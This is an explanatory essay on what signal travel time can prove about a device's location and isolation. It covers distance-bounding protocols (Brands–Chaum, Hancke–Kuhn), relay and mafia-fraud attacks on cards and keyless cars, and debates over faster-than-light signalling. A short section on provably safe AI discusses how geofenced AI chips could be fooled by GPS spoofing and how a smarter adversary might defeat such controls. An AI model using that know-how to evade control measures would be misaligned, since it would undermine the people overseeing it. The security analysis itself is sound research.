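# What the speed of light can prove about where a device is and whether it is isolated

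## What can the travel time of a signal prove?

Light travels 299,792,458 metres per second in a vacuum, or about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second), and nothing that carries information travels faster. A reply that comes back quickly must therefore have come from nearby. Several kinds of security check rely on this fact. Distance-bounding protocols let an electronic lock check that the card answering it is at the door. Delay measurements over the internet can narrow down where a computer is. Relativistic cryptography uses distance to stop two parties from conferring while somebody questions them.

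Most digital security assumes that some mathematical problem is too hard for the attacker to solve, and a better algorithm can make that assumption false. The speed of light is a physical limit that no algorithm can change. Whether it guarantees anything against a clever attacker who is bound by physics depends on what else each check assumes.

All of these methods involve a verifier and a prover. The verifier sends a challenge, times the reply and decides whether to accept a claim about the prover's position or isolation. The prover is the device or party the claim is about, and it may be dishonest.

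### From a time to a distance

Suppose the prover is at distance d, and the verifier sends it an unpredictable string of bits at time zero. Writing c for the speed of light, the challenge arrives no earlier than d/c. The prover takes some time p to produce an answer, and p cannot be negative. The answer needs at least another d/c to get back. The round-trip time t, which runs from sending the challenge to receiving the reply and includes the prover's processing, therefore satisfies

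t ≥ 2d/c + p ≥ 2d/c

and rearranging gives the distance bound:

d ≤ c·t/2

The verifier needs only its own clock and does not have to trust anything the prover reports about time. Protocols usually fix a maximum distance in advance and use the formula to calculate the longest round trip allowed. *Security Framework for Quantum Distance-Bounding* (2026), for example, has the verifier reject whenever the round trip exceeds 2B/c, where B is the maximum distance.

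A round trip of one millisecond puts the replying device within about 150 km. In glass fibre, light travels at roughly two thirds of its speed in a vacuum (c), which reduces the distance to about 100 km. *Alibi Routing* (Levin, Lee and colleagues, 2015), which describes a system for proving where internet traffic has not been, treats two thirds of c as the practical maximum speed for most transmission media.

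The 150 km limit holds whatever the prover does, but the 100 km holds only if the signal went through glass all the way. An adversary with a chain of radio links could beat the 100 km limit, because radio waves in air travel at nearly c. In *So Near and Yet So Far*, Clulow, Hancke and colleagues (2006) therefore advise designers to use a medium in which signals travel as close to the speed of light as possible, which rules out sound and counts against wires and fibre. Sound travels about a million times slower than light, so an attacker can make a distant device look close by picking up an ultrasonic challenge and forwarding it by radio (a relay attack).

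An error of one nanosecond in the measured round-trip time changes the calculated distance by 15 cm, half of what light covers in that time, because the signal goes out and back. Clulow and colleagues considered a small wireless sensor whose 8 MHz clock measures time in steps of 125 nanoseconds, so its distance resolution is about 20 metres at best.

A verifier that knows how long the prover takes to compute its answer can subtract that delay and get a tighter bound, d = c(t − p)/2 in the notation above. *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* (2015) explains that this is dangerous because a dishonest owner may overclock the device. If the verifier subtracts one millisecond for a calculation that a faster chip finishes in a tenth of that time, the spare 0.9 milliseconds allow the prover to be 135 km beyond the calculated limit. If the verifier subtracts nothing, the bound is looser but still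 true. Designers therefore like to make the timed answer trivial to compute, often a single bit.

### Near, but never far

A prover can delay its answer as long as it likes, but it cannot answer before the challenge arrives unless it can predict the challenge. *GDB* (2010), a paper on distance bounding among groups of devices, concludes that a prover can therefore pretend to be further away than it is, but not closer. The same holds for outsiders who tamper with the signal. In *Secure Positioning in Wireless Networks*, Čapkun and Hubaux (2006) reviewed ways of measuring distance by radio and found that an attacker who jams and replays signals can lengthen their measured flight time but not shorten it.

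A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that a device is nearby, but a slow reply shows almost nothing about where it is. A device that takes a full second to answer could be 150,000 km away, or it could be in the next room and delaying its reply. *Distance Lower Bounding* (Zheng, Safavi-Naini and Ahmadi, 2014) studies the reverse problem, in which a prover wants to show that it is outside some radius, and proves that no protocol can do this securely without further physical assumptions. Because slow replies prove so little, an honest device with a slow satellite connection may never be able to prove that it is where it says it is.

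A proof that a device is nearby can still show that it is not somewhere far away. If the closest point of a forbidden region is a distance D from the verifier, any round trip shorter than 2D/c proves that the device is outside the region. For example, if a verifier 1,000 km from a border receives a reply in 4 milliseconds, the device is within 600 km of the verifier and so at least 400 km from the border.

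Levin and colleagues call this kind of evidence an alibi: it proves that one event did not happen by proving that another, incompatible event did. In their system, a sender routes a packet through a relay, which marks it using a secret key. The sender then compares the measured round-trip time with the shortest possible time for a trip through both the relay and the forbidden country. If the measured time is clearly shorter, neither the packet nor its reply entered that country.

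A signal's travel time can show that a device is in Singapore only if the verifier is in or near Singapore, so a verifier in Paris cannot show this. Location schemes therefore depend on landmarks, which are trusted servers at known places. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes putting them close to major data-centre hubs to check on exported AI chips.

### Combining several verifiers

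On a map, a distance bound is a disk centred on the verifier. With several verifiers, the device must be where all the disks overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a scheme for checking rented processors. The scheme tests each candidate location against every disk and records the largest distance by which the candidate falls outside any of them. Internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues. These delays enlarge the disks, so the disks may fail to exclude a false location, but they never exclude the true one.

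Čapkun and Hubaux placed three verifiers in a triangle to establish a prover's position and not just an area. They claim that a prover cannot pretend to be at some other point inside the triangle without appearing closer to at least one corner than it is. Suppose the prover is at P and claims to be at Q, and draw the line of points equally far from both. If no corner were closer to Q than to P, all three corners would lie on P's side of that line or on the line itself. The whole triangle would then lie there too, so Q, which is on the other side, could not be inside it.

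If three verifiers are at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each 100 km from a prover at the centre, each must wait at least 0.667 milliseconds for a reply to its signal. Suppose the prover claims to be 30 km closer to the northern verifier. That position is 118 km from the other two, a distance the prover can easily fake by delaying its replies to them by about 0.12 milliseconds. But its reply to the northern verifier would have to arrive after 0.467 milliseconds, which is impossible from its real position. In three dimensions the method needs four verifiers, at the corners of a triangular pyramid. The method doesn't protect against false claims to be outside the triangle, since a point there can be further from all three corners than the prover really is. It also assumes that a single device answers all the verifiers, an assumption that several cooperating attackers would try to break.

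### Questions in two places at once

The speed of light also limits what two parties could have told each other. Two events are spacelike separated if the distance between them is greater than c, the speed of light, times the time between them. No signal could then travel from one to the other, even at light speed.

The no-signalling principle states that nothing anyone does at one of two such events can change the statistics observed at the other. If somebody at one site chooses an input A and sees an output a, while somebody at the other site chooses an input B, then

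P(a | A, B) = P(a | A)

so that B makes no difference to the odds of a. Kent (2018), in *Summoning, No-Signalling and Relativistic Bit Commitments*, gives the version for any number of sites, in which outputs do not depend on spacelike or future inputs. Sealed rooms are the other way to get this independence, as *Towards the Impossibility of Non-Signalling Privacy Amplification from Time-Like Ordering Constraints* (2012) points out, but a room can leak.

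Alikhani, Brunner and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental relativistic zero-knowledge proofs*, applied the idea on a university campus in Geneva. Two provers had to convince two verifiers that they knew the solution to a puzzle without revealing it. The researchers compare the method to police questioning suspects in separate rooms, where a lie is harder to keep consistent. In the experiment, distance kept the provers from conferring. The two sites were 390 m apart, which light takes 1.3 microseconds to cross, and each prover answered within 0.84 microseconds. In a second run, the sites were 60 m apart, which light takes 200 nanoseconds to cross, and the answers came within 192 nanoseconds.

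*Practical Relativistic Zero-Knowledge for NP* (2019) explains that the distance between the verifiers matters, not where the provers are. If both provers cheat by sitting side by side at the midpoint of the 390 m between the verifiers, a question from the first verifier travels 195 m to reach them, and an answer that uses it travels another 195 m to the second verifier. The trip again takes 1.3 microseconds, so the answer arrives too late.

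The timing rules out that an answer at one site depended on the question at the other, but it does not prove that the two parties are isolated. *Relativistic quantum cryptography* (2015) stresses that they can still communicate, only not instantly. Once the interval is over, they can tell each other everything. They may also have agreed on a plan beforehand. Two people who memorised the same list of answers will match each other perfectly without any signal passing between them. Entanglement, a quantum link between separated systems, can produce correlations that no memorised list could, and it also carries no message.

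### How such a guarantee can fail

If a signal could travel faster than light, all the bounds above would be wrong, and redesigning the protocols would not fix them. Some relativistic schemes also rely on the impossibility of copying an unknown quantum state. Kent shows that security proofs of this type do not follow from special relativity alone and need extra assumptions about the devices an adversary might own.

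A more mundane failure occurs when the law holds but another assumption is false. Timing shows only that *something* nearby answered. The verifier relies on a secret key to identify the device, and Clulow and colleagues note that a malicious prover can always give its keys to a closer accomplice. The verifier may also be wrong about its own position, in which case the disk on the map has the wrong centre. Its clock may be wrong too. In the Geneva experiment over 390 m, the verifiers synchronised their clocks by GPS, and the figures leave about 460 nanoseconds of slack. If one clock slipped by more than that in the wrong direction, the provers would have time to communicate. Čapkun and Hubaux reported in 2006 that a satellite simulator able to fool most civilian GPS receivers rented for $1,000 a month. The challenge is also supposed to be unpredictable, but a prover can guess its last bit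 and start to answer early.

A verifier can also fail to learn what it wanted to know even when the law holds, the assumptions hold and the prover passes honestly. Levin and colleagues acknowledge that their alibi shows a packet avoided a country, but that a machine along the route may have copied the packet and sent the copy there later. Isolation tests have a subtler version of this problem. In *Two Provers in Isolation*, Crépeau, Salvail and colleagues examined schemes in which two separated provers commit to a hidden bit that they should not be able to change later. The schemes are secure against classical provers, but provers who share entanglement can change the bit without communicating. Fehr and Fillinger (2015), in *Multi-Prover Commitments Against Non-Signaling Attacks*, add that some schemes withstand quantum provers but fail against hypothetical provers limited only by the no-signalling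 principle. Alikhani and colleagues think the Geneva protocol is probably safe against entangled provers but have no proof. These attacks could instead be classed as cases of a false assumption (that the provers are not quantum), but better isolation would still not prevent them, because the provers were already perfectly isolated.

*Relativistic quantum cryptography* remarks that relativistic schemes are often advertised as "guaranteed by the laws of physics". More exactly, as long as the law and the listed assumptions hold, no strategy lets a prover pass while the claim is false, whatever its computing power and whatever algorithms anyone invents later. An attacker therefore has to violate one of those assumptions, for example by stealing a key, faking a satellite signal or stationing an accomplice near the verifier. The Alibi Routing project's website similarly notes that an active adversary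 could manipulate typical internet delays but not the speed of light.

Many practical systems meet this standard only in part. Levin and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot forge the code with which a relay marks a packet, which depends on a mathematical problem being too hard to solve. If somebody found a way to forge such codes, the travel time would still prove that some device within the distance bound had answered, but we could no longer be sure which one.

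## How certain is it that no signal outruns light?

The distance bound requires only one principle from physics, that no message travels faster than light does in a vacuum. Many things that are not messages do move faster, and experimenters have measured some of them in the laboratory, so the definition of a signal matters. For security purposes, a signal is anything that lets a choice made in one place change what somebody can observe in another.

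### Things that move faster than light

If a laser pointed at the Moon turns by more than about 45 degrees a second, its spot crosses the lunar surface faster than light. Nobody on the Moon can use the spot to send a message, because the spot at each place consists of different light, which came from Earth at the ordinary speed. If someone on the Moon holds a red filter in the beam, the spot turns red there and nowhere else. Philosophers call cases of this kind "pseudo-causal processes". Earman (2014) discusses them in *No superluminal propagation for classical relativistic and relativistic quantum fields* ("superluminal" means faster than light).

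Waves are harder to assess because a wave has more than one speed. The crests of a single-frequency wave move at the phase velocity, c/n, where n is the refractive index of the material. In glass, n is greater than 1 for visible light but can be slightly less than 1 for X-rays, whose crests then move faster than c. Weatherall (2014) explains in *Against Dogma* that the usual reply is that a pure single-frequency wave has no beginning or end, so anyone who sees a small piece of it can work out the rest, and its crests carry no new information.

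To send something, the sender has to vary the wave, for example by making a pulse. The peak of a pulse moves at roughly the group velocity:

v = c / (n + ω·dn/dω)

Here ω is the frequency and dn/dω is how fast the refractive index changes with frequency. If n falls steeply enough as the frequency rises, the denominator drops below 1 and the peak travels faster than c. The denominator can even become negative, as in an experiment in 2000 where the peak of a light pulse left a 6 cm cell of caesium vapour before it had entered, 62 nanoseconds earlier than if it had crossed a vacuum.

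Pulses can carry information, so this looks much more like a violation of the light-speed limit, and physicists worried about it at meetings around 1910. In 1914, Arnold Sommerfeld published an answer based on the front of the wave, the first moment at which there is any wave at all. The vapour amplifies the leading edge of the pulse, which is already inside the cell, and that edge grows into something that looks like the original peak. The front itself doesn't travel faster than c. A timed challenge depends on the front, since nothing the verifier sends can affect the prover before the front arrives.

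In quantum theory, a particle can tunnel through a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb. Disconzi (2022) proved from the Dirac equation, the relativistic equation for the electron, that a tunnelling electron stays inside its future light cone, the region that light from its starting point could reach. This contradicts claims by some physicists that tunnelling can carry signals faster than light. A wave described by another relativistic equation, the Klein–Gordon equation, can be zero outside some region at one moment and non-zero far away very soon afterwards. *Relativistic Locality from Electromagnetism to Quantum Field Theory* (2024) points out that the starting data for this equation include the wave's rate of change as well as its value. In these cases the rate of change already extended outside the region, so nothing had to outrun light.

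### Why entanglement cannot carry a message

Suppose Alice and Bob are far apart and each hold one of two entangled particles. Whenever they make the same measurement, they get the same answer, 0 or 1, and each answer comes up half the time. When Alice measures her particle, she learns at once what Bob will get from the same measurement. But she cannot choose her own answer, so Bob still gets each answer half the time.

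Alice might try to send a message by choosing which measurement to make. Her choice determines the pair of states Bob's particle could end up in, but she cannot control which of the two it is. When Bob averages over both possibilities, he gets the same half-and-half statistics as before.

The general argument takes three lines. Let ρ be the shared quantum state. Whatever Alice does, a set of operators K₁, K₂ and so on can describe it, one for each possible outcome. Her probabilities must add up to 1, which requires Σ K†K = 1. If the operator F stands for a particular result on Bob's side, the probability that he sees it is

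P = Σ Tr[(K ⊗ 1) ρ (K† ⊗ 1)(1 ⊗ F)]

= Tr[ρ (Σ K†K ⊗ F)]

= Tr[ρ (1 ⊗ F)]

Alice's operators have dropped out, so nothing she does to her particle changes Bob's odds.

The second line assumes that Alice's operation acts only on her half and that its order relative to Bob's measurement makes no difference. Quantum field theory builds this in from the start for measurements at spacelike separation. The argument therefore shows that entanglement adds no new way to signal, but it does not independently prove that nothing outruns light.

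### Does relativity itself forbid faster signals?

Many physicists and philosophers dispute the common textbook claim that the limit is a consequence of special relativity. The traditional argument for that claim is Einstein's. Galina Weinstein (2012), in *Einstein on the Impossibility of Superluminal Velocities*, dates it to 1907, the year he discussed apparently superluminal waves in absorbing materials with the physicist Wilhelm Wien.

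Suppose a signal covers a distance x at a speed W greater than c, so that it takes a time x/W. For an observer who moves in the same direction at speed v, relativity gives the travel time as

t′ = γx(1/W − v/c²)

where γ is a positive number that depends on v. If v is greater than c²/W, the travel time is negative, and for this observer the signal arrives before it leaves. With a signal at four times the speed of light, this happens for anyone moving faster than a quarter of the speed of light.

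Two faster-than-light signals can form a causal loop. Suppose a sender on Earth transmits a question at 4c to a spacecraft that is receding at 0.8c and is 300,000 km away when the signal arrives. The crew reply immediately with a signal that travels at 4c as measured on board. The reply reaches Earth about 0.44 seconds before the question was sent, so the sender could read it and then decide not to send the question.

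This contradiction follows from relativity's formulas for converting times and distances only if we also assume that the transmitter works equally well on Earth and on the moving spacecraft, and that somebody could set up the loop.

Geroch (2010) rejects the second of these in *Faster Than Light?*. He treats every physical system as a set of field equations that fix a "causal cone", the set of directions in spacetime in which the system can send signals. For electromagnetism this is the light cone. For a simple fluid it is a sound cone, with the speed of sound v given by (v/c)² = dp/dρ, where p is pressure and ρ is density. If the pressure rose fast enough with density, sound in the fluid would travel faster than light, and the equations would still give definite predictions from suitable starting conditions. In his view, special relativity is one more system with its own cone, which does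 not limit the cones of other systems.

Geroch's version of the loop uses two pipes of this fluid, one moving rapidly past the other. He replies that an experimenter can choose only the starting conditions, and the equations determine what happens next. No permitted starting conditions lead to the looped arrangement, so an attempt to create it would fail at some point, for example because the fluid resisted the push. He gives a similar answer to the familiar point that a particle's mass grows without limit as it approaches c. The formula for this increase describes particles made of fields that share the light cone, and particles made of some other field would obey a different formula. Geroch says he isn't sure this is the right perspective.

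One worry about his proposal is that equations allowing faster-than-light signals might be less predictive. *Predictability of Subluminal and Superluminal Wave Equations* tested this on one simplified field, whose equation has a slower-than-light and a faster-than-light form, and found that the slower-than-light form was less predictive.

Others reach a similar conclusion by different routes. Steven Weinstein (2002), in *Superluminal Signalling*, argues that special relativity does not prohibit faster-than-light signals, though there is no reason to think anyone can send them. Peacock (2013), in *Would Superluminal Influences Violate the Principle of Relativity?*, addresses the objections that faster-than-light influences would single out a special frame of reference, reveal absolute motion or conflict with the relativity of simultaneity. He thinks the first two rest on elementary misunderstandings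 of spacetime geometry but grants that the third has some basis.

According to *Would the Existence of CTCs Allow for Nonlocal Signaling?* (2016), the philosopher Tim Maudlin holds that any rule strong enough to exclude the paradoxes would most likely contradict relativity. For example, a law that allowed faster-than-light signals only in one special frame would prevent loops, but in relativity no frame is special. Anyone who wants both relativity and faster-than-light signals would therefore have to accept that loops are possible. Fayngold (2022) defends the traditional view in *The impossibility of one-way superluminal signaling in the framework of modern Physics*, a reply to a critic. He claims that relativity rules out even a single one-way faster-than-light signal, because different observers would disagree about which end was the sender. This point remains contested.

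Earman uses much of Geroch's framework for a more conservative purpose. He proposes a condition sufficient to keep a field from propagating faster than light, and reports that a quantum version provably holds for some quantum fields. Weatherall reads this condition as a precise statement of what physicists' theories ought to exclude.

Weatherall's own contribution concerns Sommerfeld's proof about wave fronts, which assumes, among other things, that the refractive index approaches 1 at very high frequencies. Atomic theory supports this assumption about matter, which doesn't depend on relativity. Weatherall describes an idealised material whose index is below 1 at every frequency. The material obeys a relativistic form of Maxwell's equations, yet wave fronts in it outrun c. He doesn't suggest that anyone could make it.

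I find the case against the textbook view fairly strong, at least in its claim that nobody derives the speed limit from relativity without adding a premise about causal order or which fields exist. None of these authors knows of a field that breaks the limit. But if the limit depends on which fields exist, our confidence in it has to come from measurement.

### What the measurements show

The most direct tests compare the speed of light in different directions. In a modern version of the Michelson–Morley experiment, published in 2015, physicists from Berlin and Perth rotated a pair of chilled sapphire resonators for about a year and found that the speed was the same in every direction to about one part in 10¹⁸.

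Physicists use gamma-ray bursts to test whether very energetic light travels at a different speed, as some theories of quantum gravity suggest. In October 2022 the Chinese observatory LHAASO recorded more than 60,000 high-energy photons from the burst GRB 221009A, whose light had travelled for about two billion years. Even a tiny difference in speed would have spread out the photons' arrival times according to their energy. The LHAASO team found no such spread and concluded in 2024 that, if speed changes in proportion to energy, the energy scale of the effect is more than ten times the Planck energy, where physicists expect quantum gravity to matter. The speed of a photon of one teraelectronvolt, about a trillion times the energy of visible light, would then differ from c by less than one part in 10¹⁷. The limits are much weaker if the effect grows with the square of the energy.

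These results apply only to light. Gravity was tested separately in 2017, when detectors picked up gravitational waves from two colliding neutron stars about 130 million light years away, followed 1.7 seconds later by gamma rays. Even if the waves and the gamma rays left together and the whole delay came from a difference in speed, the gravitational waves were faster than light by less than one part in 10¹⁵.

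Neutrinos provided the most famous apparent exception. In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos sent 730 km through the Earth's crust, from CERN near Geneva to the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. Light takes 2.4 milliseconds to travel that distance, so the neutrinos appeared to be faster by 25 parts in a million. The stated uncertainty was only about 10 nanoseconds, so the result was very unlikely to be due to chance.

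Earlier evidence already counted against OPERA's result. In 1987, neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light years away reached Earth roughly three hours before its light, as astronomers expect, because neutrinos escape from a collapsing star sooner. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years before the light. This made a new law of nature harder to believe, but it didn't settle the matter, because the 1987 neutrinos had far less energy than OPERA's.

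The cause was a badly connected fibre-optic cable, which delayed the GPS timing signal by about 70 nanoseconds. A clock that ran slightly fast partly cancelled the error. With both corrected, the revised version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS* (2011) found that the arrival times of 15,223 neutrino events agreed with the speed of light. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2012) also found agreement in a follow-up with a dedicated beam. Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012) found the same with a second detector in the same beam, in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector at the CNGS*.

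Most physicists had rightly suspected the equipment from the start. A century of experiments supported the speed limit, while the new result depended on a long chain of cables, clocks and satellite receivers, any of which could be faulty. A verifier who times replies relies on a similar chain, usually with far fewer people checking it. An error of 60 nanoseconds in a round-trip time shifts the distance bound by 9 metres. That is too small to matter when checking whether a computer is in France, but it could let a car unlock when its key is still inside the house.

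### Curved space and very small effects

Relativistic cryptographers usually also state the assumption that everyone knows the geometry of the space where the protocol takes place. In general relativity, mass bends spacetime, so the flat-space formula is only an approximation. Near the Earth's surface the correction is of the order of one part in a billion, or less than a millimetre over 150 km.

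A signal sent through a wormhole, a hypothetical shortcut between distant places, could arrive far too early for the distance bound to hold, without ever overtaking light on the same path. Nobody has found a wormhole, but the bound assumes that an attacker doesn't have one. *What is faster -- light or gravity?* (2014) shows that, under stated assumptions, general relativity forbids gravitational signals faster than light, but suggests that quantum effects in the early universe or near black holes might allow them.

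Quantum theory also predicts that light moves slightly faster than c as it crosses the gap between two metal plates placed very close together. For a gap of a thousandth of a millimetre, the predicted increase in speed is less than one part in 10³⁰. Nobody has measured this effect, and an attacker couldn't use it.

### A limit on cleverer adversaries

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that people should use mathematical proofs to control highly capable AI, because no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. They use physical law mainly as a comparison. They want hardware on which running an unapproved program is as impossible as building a device for faster-than-light travel.

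The comparison works well for the speed limit, because no amount of intelligence shortens the time a signal needs to cover 1,000 km. But the distance bound also depends on clocks and equipment, and a smarter prover may find ways to attack them.

Tegmark and Omohundro's own proposal for "geofenced" AI chips shows the difficulty. The chips would measure their location with a built-in GPS module and run only where the rules allow. Tegmark and Omohundro say this could provably guarantee non-proliferation, but a satellite simulator like the one Čapkun and Hubaux described could fool the module without sending anything faster than light. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise that sensors are a weak point, and list creating "provably valid sensors" as an open problem.

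The AI researcher Ben Goertzel also doubts the physical premise. In a passage quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he warns that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physics is next revised. This objection is stronger against proofs about everything an AI might do than against a distance bound, which relies on a single, heavily tested fact. Any new theory would have to reproduce the measurements above, but it could still include an unknown field of the kind Geroch imagines. An adversary who discovered such a field and built a transmitter for it could defeat every timing check. A more intelligent adversary would be more likely to make that discovery, though no experiment so far gives any sign that such a field exists.

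## How do distance-bounding protocols work, and how have they failed?

The best-known way to make a distant device seem near is the relay attack, in which an attacker passes messages between a verifier and the genuine device. *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* traces the idea to a puzzle that the mathematician John Conway posed in 1976, in which a little girl has to defeat a chess grandmaster by correspondence. She plays two grandmasters at once, with white against one and black against the other, and copies each one's moves to the other, so she beats one of them unless the games are drawn.

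Drimer and Murdoch's *Keep your enemies close* describes a relay attack on bank cards. Alice puts her card into a restaurant terminal to pay $20. The waiter has connected the terminal to a laptop behind the counter instead of the bank. His accomplice is at a jeweller's, about to pay $2,000 for a diamond ring with a counterfeit card. The counterfeit card and the laptop relay messages between the jeweller's terminal and Alice's real card. When Alice types her PIN, she authorises the payment for the ring.

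Even stronger encryption doesn't stop a relay attack, because the attackers never need to break it. The genuine card still proves that it holds the secret key. *Applying recent secure element relay attack scenarios to the real world* (2012) describes a relay as a simple range extension, in which neither of the two relaying devices has to understand the messages it forwards.

Adi Shamir had claimed that an identification protocol he designed with Amos Fiat would stay secure even if somebody ran it a million times in a Mafia-owned shop. Yvo Desmedt and colleagues pointed out that the shop could relay the messages, and named the attack "mafia fraud". Many authors use "mafia fraud" and "relay attack" interchangeably. Others use "relay attack" only when the attacker forwards messages unchanged, and "mafia fraud" when the attacker may also alter them.

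Car thieves use relays too. A keyless-entry car unlocks when it can exchange radio messages with its key, on the assumption that a key within radio range must be close. *A Critical Roadmap to Driver Authentication via CAN Bus* (2025) recounts an experiment by Francillon, Danev and Čapkun, who relayed the signals of ten vehicles from eight manufacturers. They could unlock and start vehicles with the key up to 50 metres away, and the equipment for such an attack costs between $100 and $1,000. A relay over 50 metres adds at least a third of a microsecond to the round trip, which the car could have detected with a sufficiently precise clock.

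### Brands and Chaum's protocol

Brands and Chaum (1994), in *Distance-Bounding Protocols*, published the first protocol that times the exchange of single bits. They had presented it at a conference the year before. In the version for a prover who may be dishonest, it has three steps:

1. **Commitment.** The prover picks n random bits, M₁ to Mₙ, and sends the verifier a cryptographic hash of them. The hash hides the bits but stops the prover from changing them later.
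2. **Rapid exchange.** In each of n rounds, the verifier sends one random bit Cᵢ and the prover immediately returns Rᵢ = Cᵢ ⊕ Mᵢ, which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. The verifier times every round.
3. **Signature.** The prover reveals M and signs all the challenges and responses with its key. The verifier checks the hash, the responses, the signature and the times.

Suppose the genuine prover is far away and an attacker stands next to the verifier. If she waits for each challenge and forwards it to the prover, the answer comes back too late. If she guesses each response instead, she will be right half the time.

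She could also question the prover early, with challenges she has made up. Each answer tells her the hidden bit Mᵢ, since she knows which challenge she sent, and she can then answer the verifier's real challenges perfectly. But the prover goes on to sign the challenges that it received, and those match the verifier's only if she guessed all of them correctly. Either way her chance of passing n rounds is

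(1/2)ⁿ

or about one in a million for 20 rounds.

The commitment protects against a different attack, in which the prover itself is dishonest and too far away. To appear close enough, it has to send each response before the challenge reaches it. Without the commitment, it could send any bit early and afterwards claim whichever Mᵢ makes that bit correct. With M fixed, the correct response depends on a challenge the prover hasn't seen, so it is again right half the time.

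### Hancke and Kuhn's protocol

Signing a message takes a lot of computation for a cheap contactless token powered by the reader's radio field. *An RFID Distance Bounding Protocol* (Hancke and Kuhn, 2005) therefore presents a protocol without signatures for RFID, the technology behind contactless tags and cards. The verifier and the prover share a secret key K. The verifier first sends a nonce, a number it will never reuse. Both sides feed the key and the nonce into a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random to anyone without the key, and split the output into two rows of n bits.

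In each of the timed rounds that follow, the verifier sends a random bit. If the bit is 0, the prover replies with the next bit of the first row, and if it is 1, with the next bit of the second. The prover then discards the bit it did not use. In Hancke and Kuhn's example, the rows begin 1001 and 0111, so the challenges 0, 1, 0, 0 produce the answers 1, 1, 0, 1. The protocol ends after the last round, because only someone with the key could have known the rows.

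The missing signature gives a relaying attacker more room. She can speed up the token's clock slightly and question it before the verifier asks. Half the time she guesses the coming challenge correctly and gets the right answer in advance. Otherwise the token has thrown away the bit she needed, and she has to guess it, which works half the time. Her chance in each round is therefore

½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾

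and over n rounds it is (3/4)ⁿ. To push this below 2⁻⁶⁴, the verifier needs n ≥ 64 / log₂(4/3) ≈ 154.2, or 155 rounds, where Brands and Chaum's protocol needs 64. With only 64 rounds, the attacker would succeed about once in a hundred million attempts.

A dishonest prover that is too far away has the same odds. It knows both rows, so wherever they contain the same bit it can answer early without knowing the challenge. That happens in half the rounds, and in the others it has to guess.

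An attacker who could run the token twice with the same nonce, using opposite challenges the second time, would learn both rows completely. Hancke and Kuhn assume the token can detect a clock running at double speed, which leaves no time for a second run. Where that isn't practical, the token adds its own nonce, so a second run produces different rows.

Radio noise also corrupts some of the single-bit messages, so a usable protocol has to accept a few wrong answers, which helps attackers too. If the verifier allows up to 4 errors in 64 rounds, an attacker who guesses every bit has a chance of about 2⁻⁴⁵ of passing, instead of 2⁻⁶⁴. Adding rounds can bring that chance back down.

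### Who is cheating whom

Researchers distinguish several frauds by who is dishonest and where they are. In distance fraud, a dishonest prover who is too far away tries to pass alone. In mafia fraud, the distant prover is honest and an outsider exploits it. In terrorist fraud, the distant prover is dishonest and helps an accomplice near the verifier. Stajano, Wong and Christianson give the example of a terrorist at a border who answers the immigration officer's questions with answers that a sympathetic citizen supplies from elsewhere.

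In distance hijacking, an attack added to the list later, a dishonest prover far from the verifier exploits an honest one nearby. Brands and Chaum's protocol as described above is vulnerable because its rapid exchange doesn't depend on anyone's key. The dishonest prover can let the honest one answer all the timed challenges, then block the honest prover's signature and send its own. In Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, every answer depends on the prover's key, so the honest prover's answers wouldn't match the dishonest prover's key.

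Cryptographers turn these descriptions into experiments they can prove theorems about. *Security evaluation of quantum distance-bounding protocols via semidefinite programming* (2026) defines these experiments for protocols that use quantum signals, following the same pattern as for ordinary protocols. In the distance-fraud experiment, a dishonest prover farther away than the permitted maximum distance B runs the complete protocol. In the mafia-fraud experiment, the honest prover is beyond B, and two cooperating adversaries may first hold many practice sessions in which they relay, delay, drop, alter or inject messages. The protocol is secure if the adversaries' advantage is negligible, meaning it shrinks extremely fast as the designers lengthen the keys and nonces.

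The definition covers only adversaries who obey the timing restrictions and whose computing time is reasonable, though they may have quantum computers. It therefore assumes the speed-of-light limit, and most of what remains to prove is that nobody can predict the response bits or forge the final message without the key. An adversary with unlimited computing power could work out the key, and would then need only a device near the verifier.

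### The prover who helps

Terrorist fraud is the hardest of these cases because the accomplice is nearby, so the response times correctly indicate a nearby device. The verifier can detect the fraud only if the accomplice lacks the knowledge to answer. If the prover hands over its key, no protocol can distinguish the accomplice from the prover.

The published definitions therefore exclude that case. *Distance-Bounding Proof of Knowledge to Avoid Real-Time Attacks*, Bussard and Bagga's early attempt at a defence, assumes that the prover never discloses its valuable private key, even when it is willing to help. *Security Framework for Quantum Distance-Bounding* counts an attack as terrorist fraud only if the help is "non-transferable", meaning that the accomplice cannot use it to pass again alone. A protocol that is secure in this sense forces the prover either to refuse to help or to give away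 something the accomplice can reuse.

Hancke and Kuhn's protocol doesn't force that choice, and its designers said they assumed no such collusion. A dishonest prover can compute the two rows for one session and send them to an accomplice before the timed rounds start. The accomplice can then answer every challenge correctly but learns nothing about the key from the rows.

Reid and colleagues tried to close this gap by making the second row equal to the first row combined with the key x, bit by bit. Anyone who holds both rows can then calculate x, so a prover who wants to keep x secret will not share them. *Towards Secure Distance Bounding*, by Boureanu, Mitrokotsa and Vaudenay, describes an attack that this change made possible. An attacker sits between the verifier and an honest prover who is close by, and relays everything except for one challenge, which she flips. The prover's reply gives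 her a bit from one row. She sends the verifier a guess at the bit from the other row, and learns whether it was right from whether the verifier accepts or rejects. The two bits together reveal one bit of x. By repeating this for each position, she obtains the whole key and can then answer the verifier without the prover.

A later protocol, which Boureanu and colleagues call TDB, uses three possible challenges. The responses to the first two are bits from two random rows, and the response to the third combines both bits with a bit of the key x. The three responses together reveal that bit of x, but any two reveal nothing about it. An outsider who flips challenges therefore learns nothing useful, while a prover who gives an accomplice the responses to all three challenges also gives away the key.

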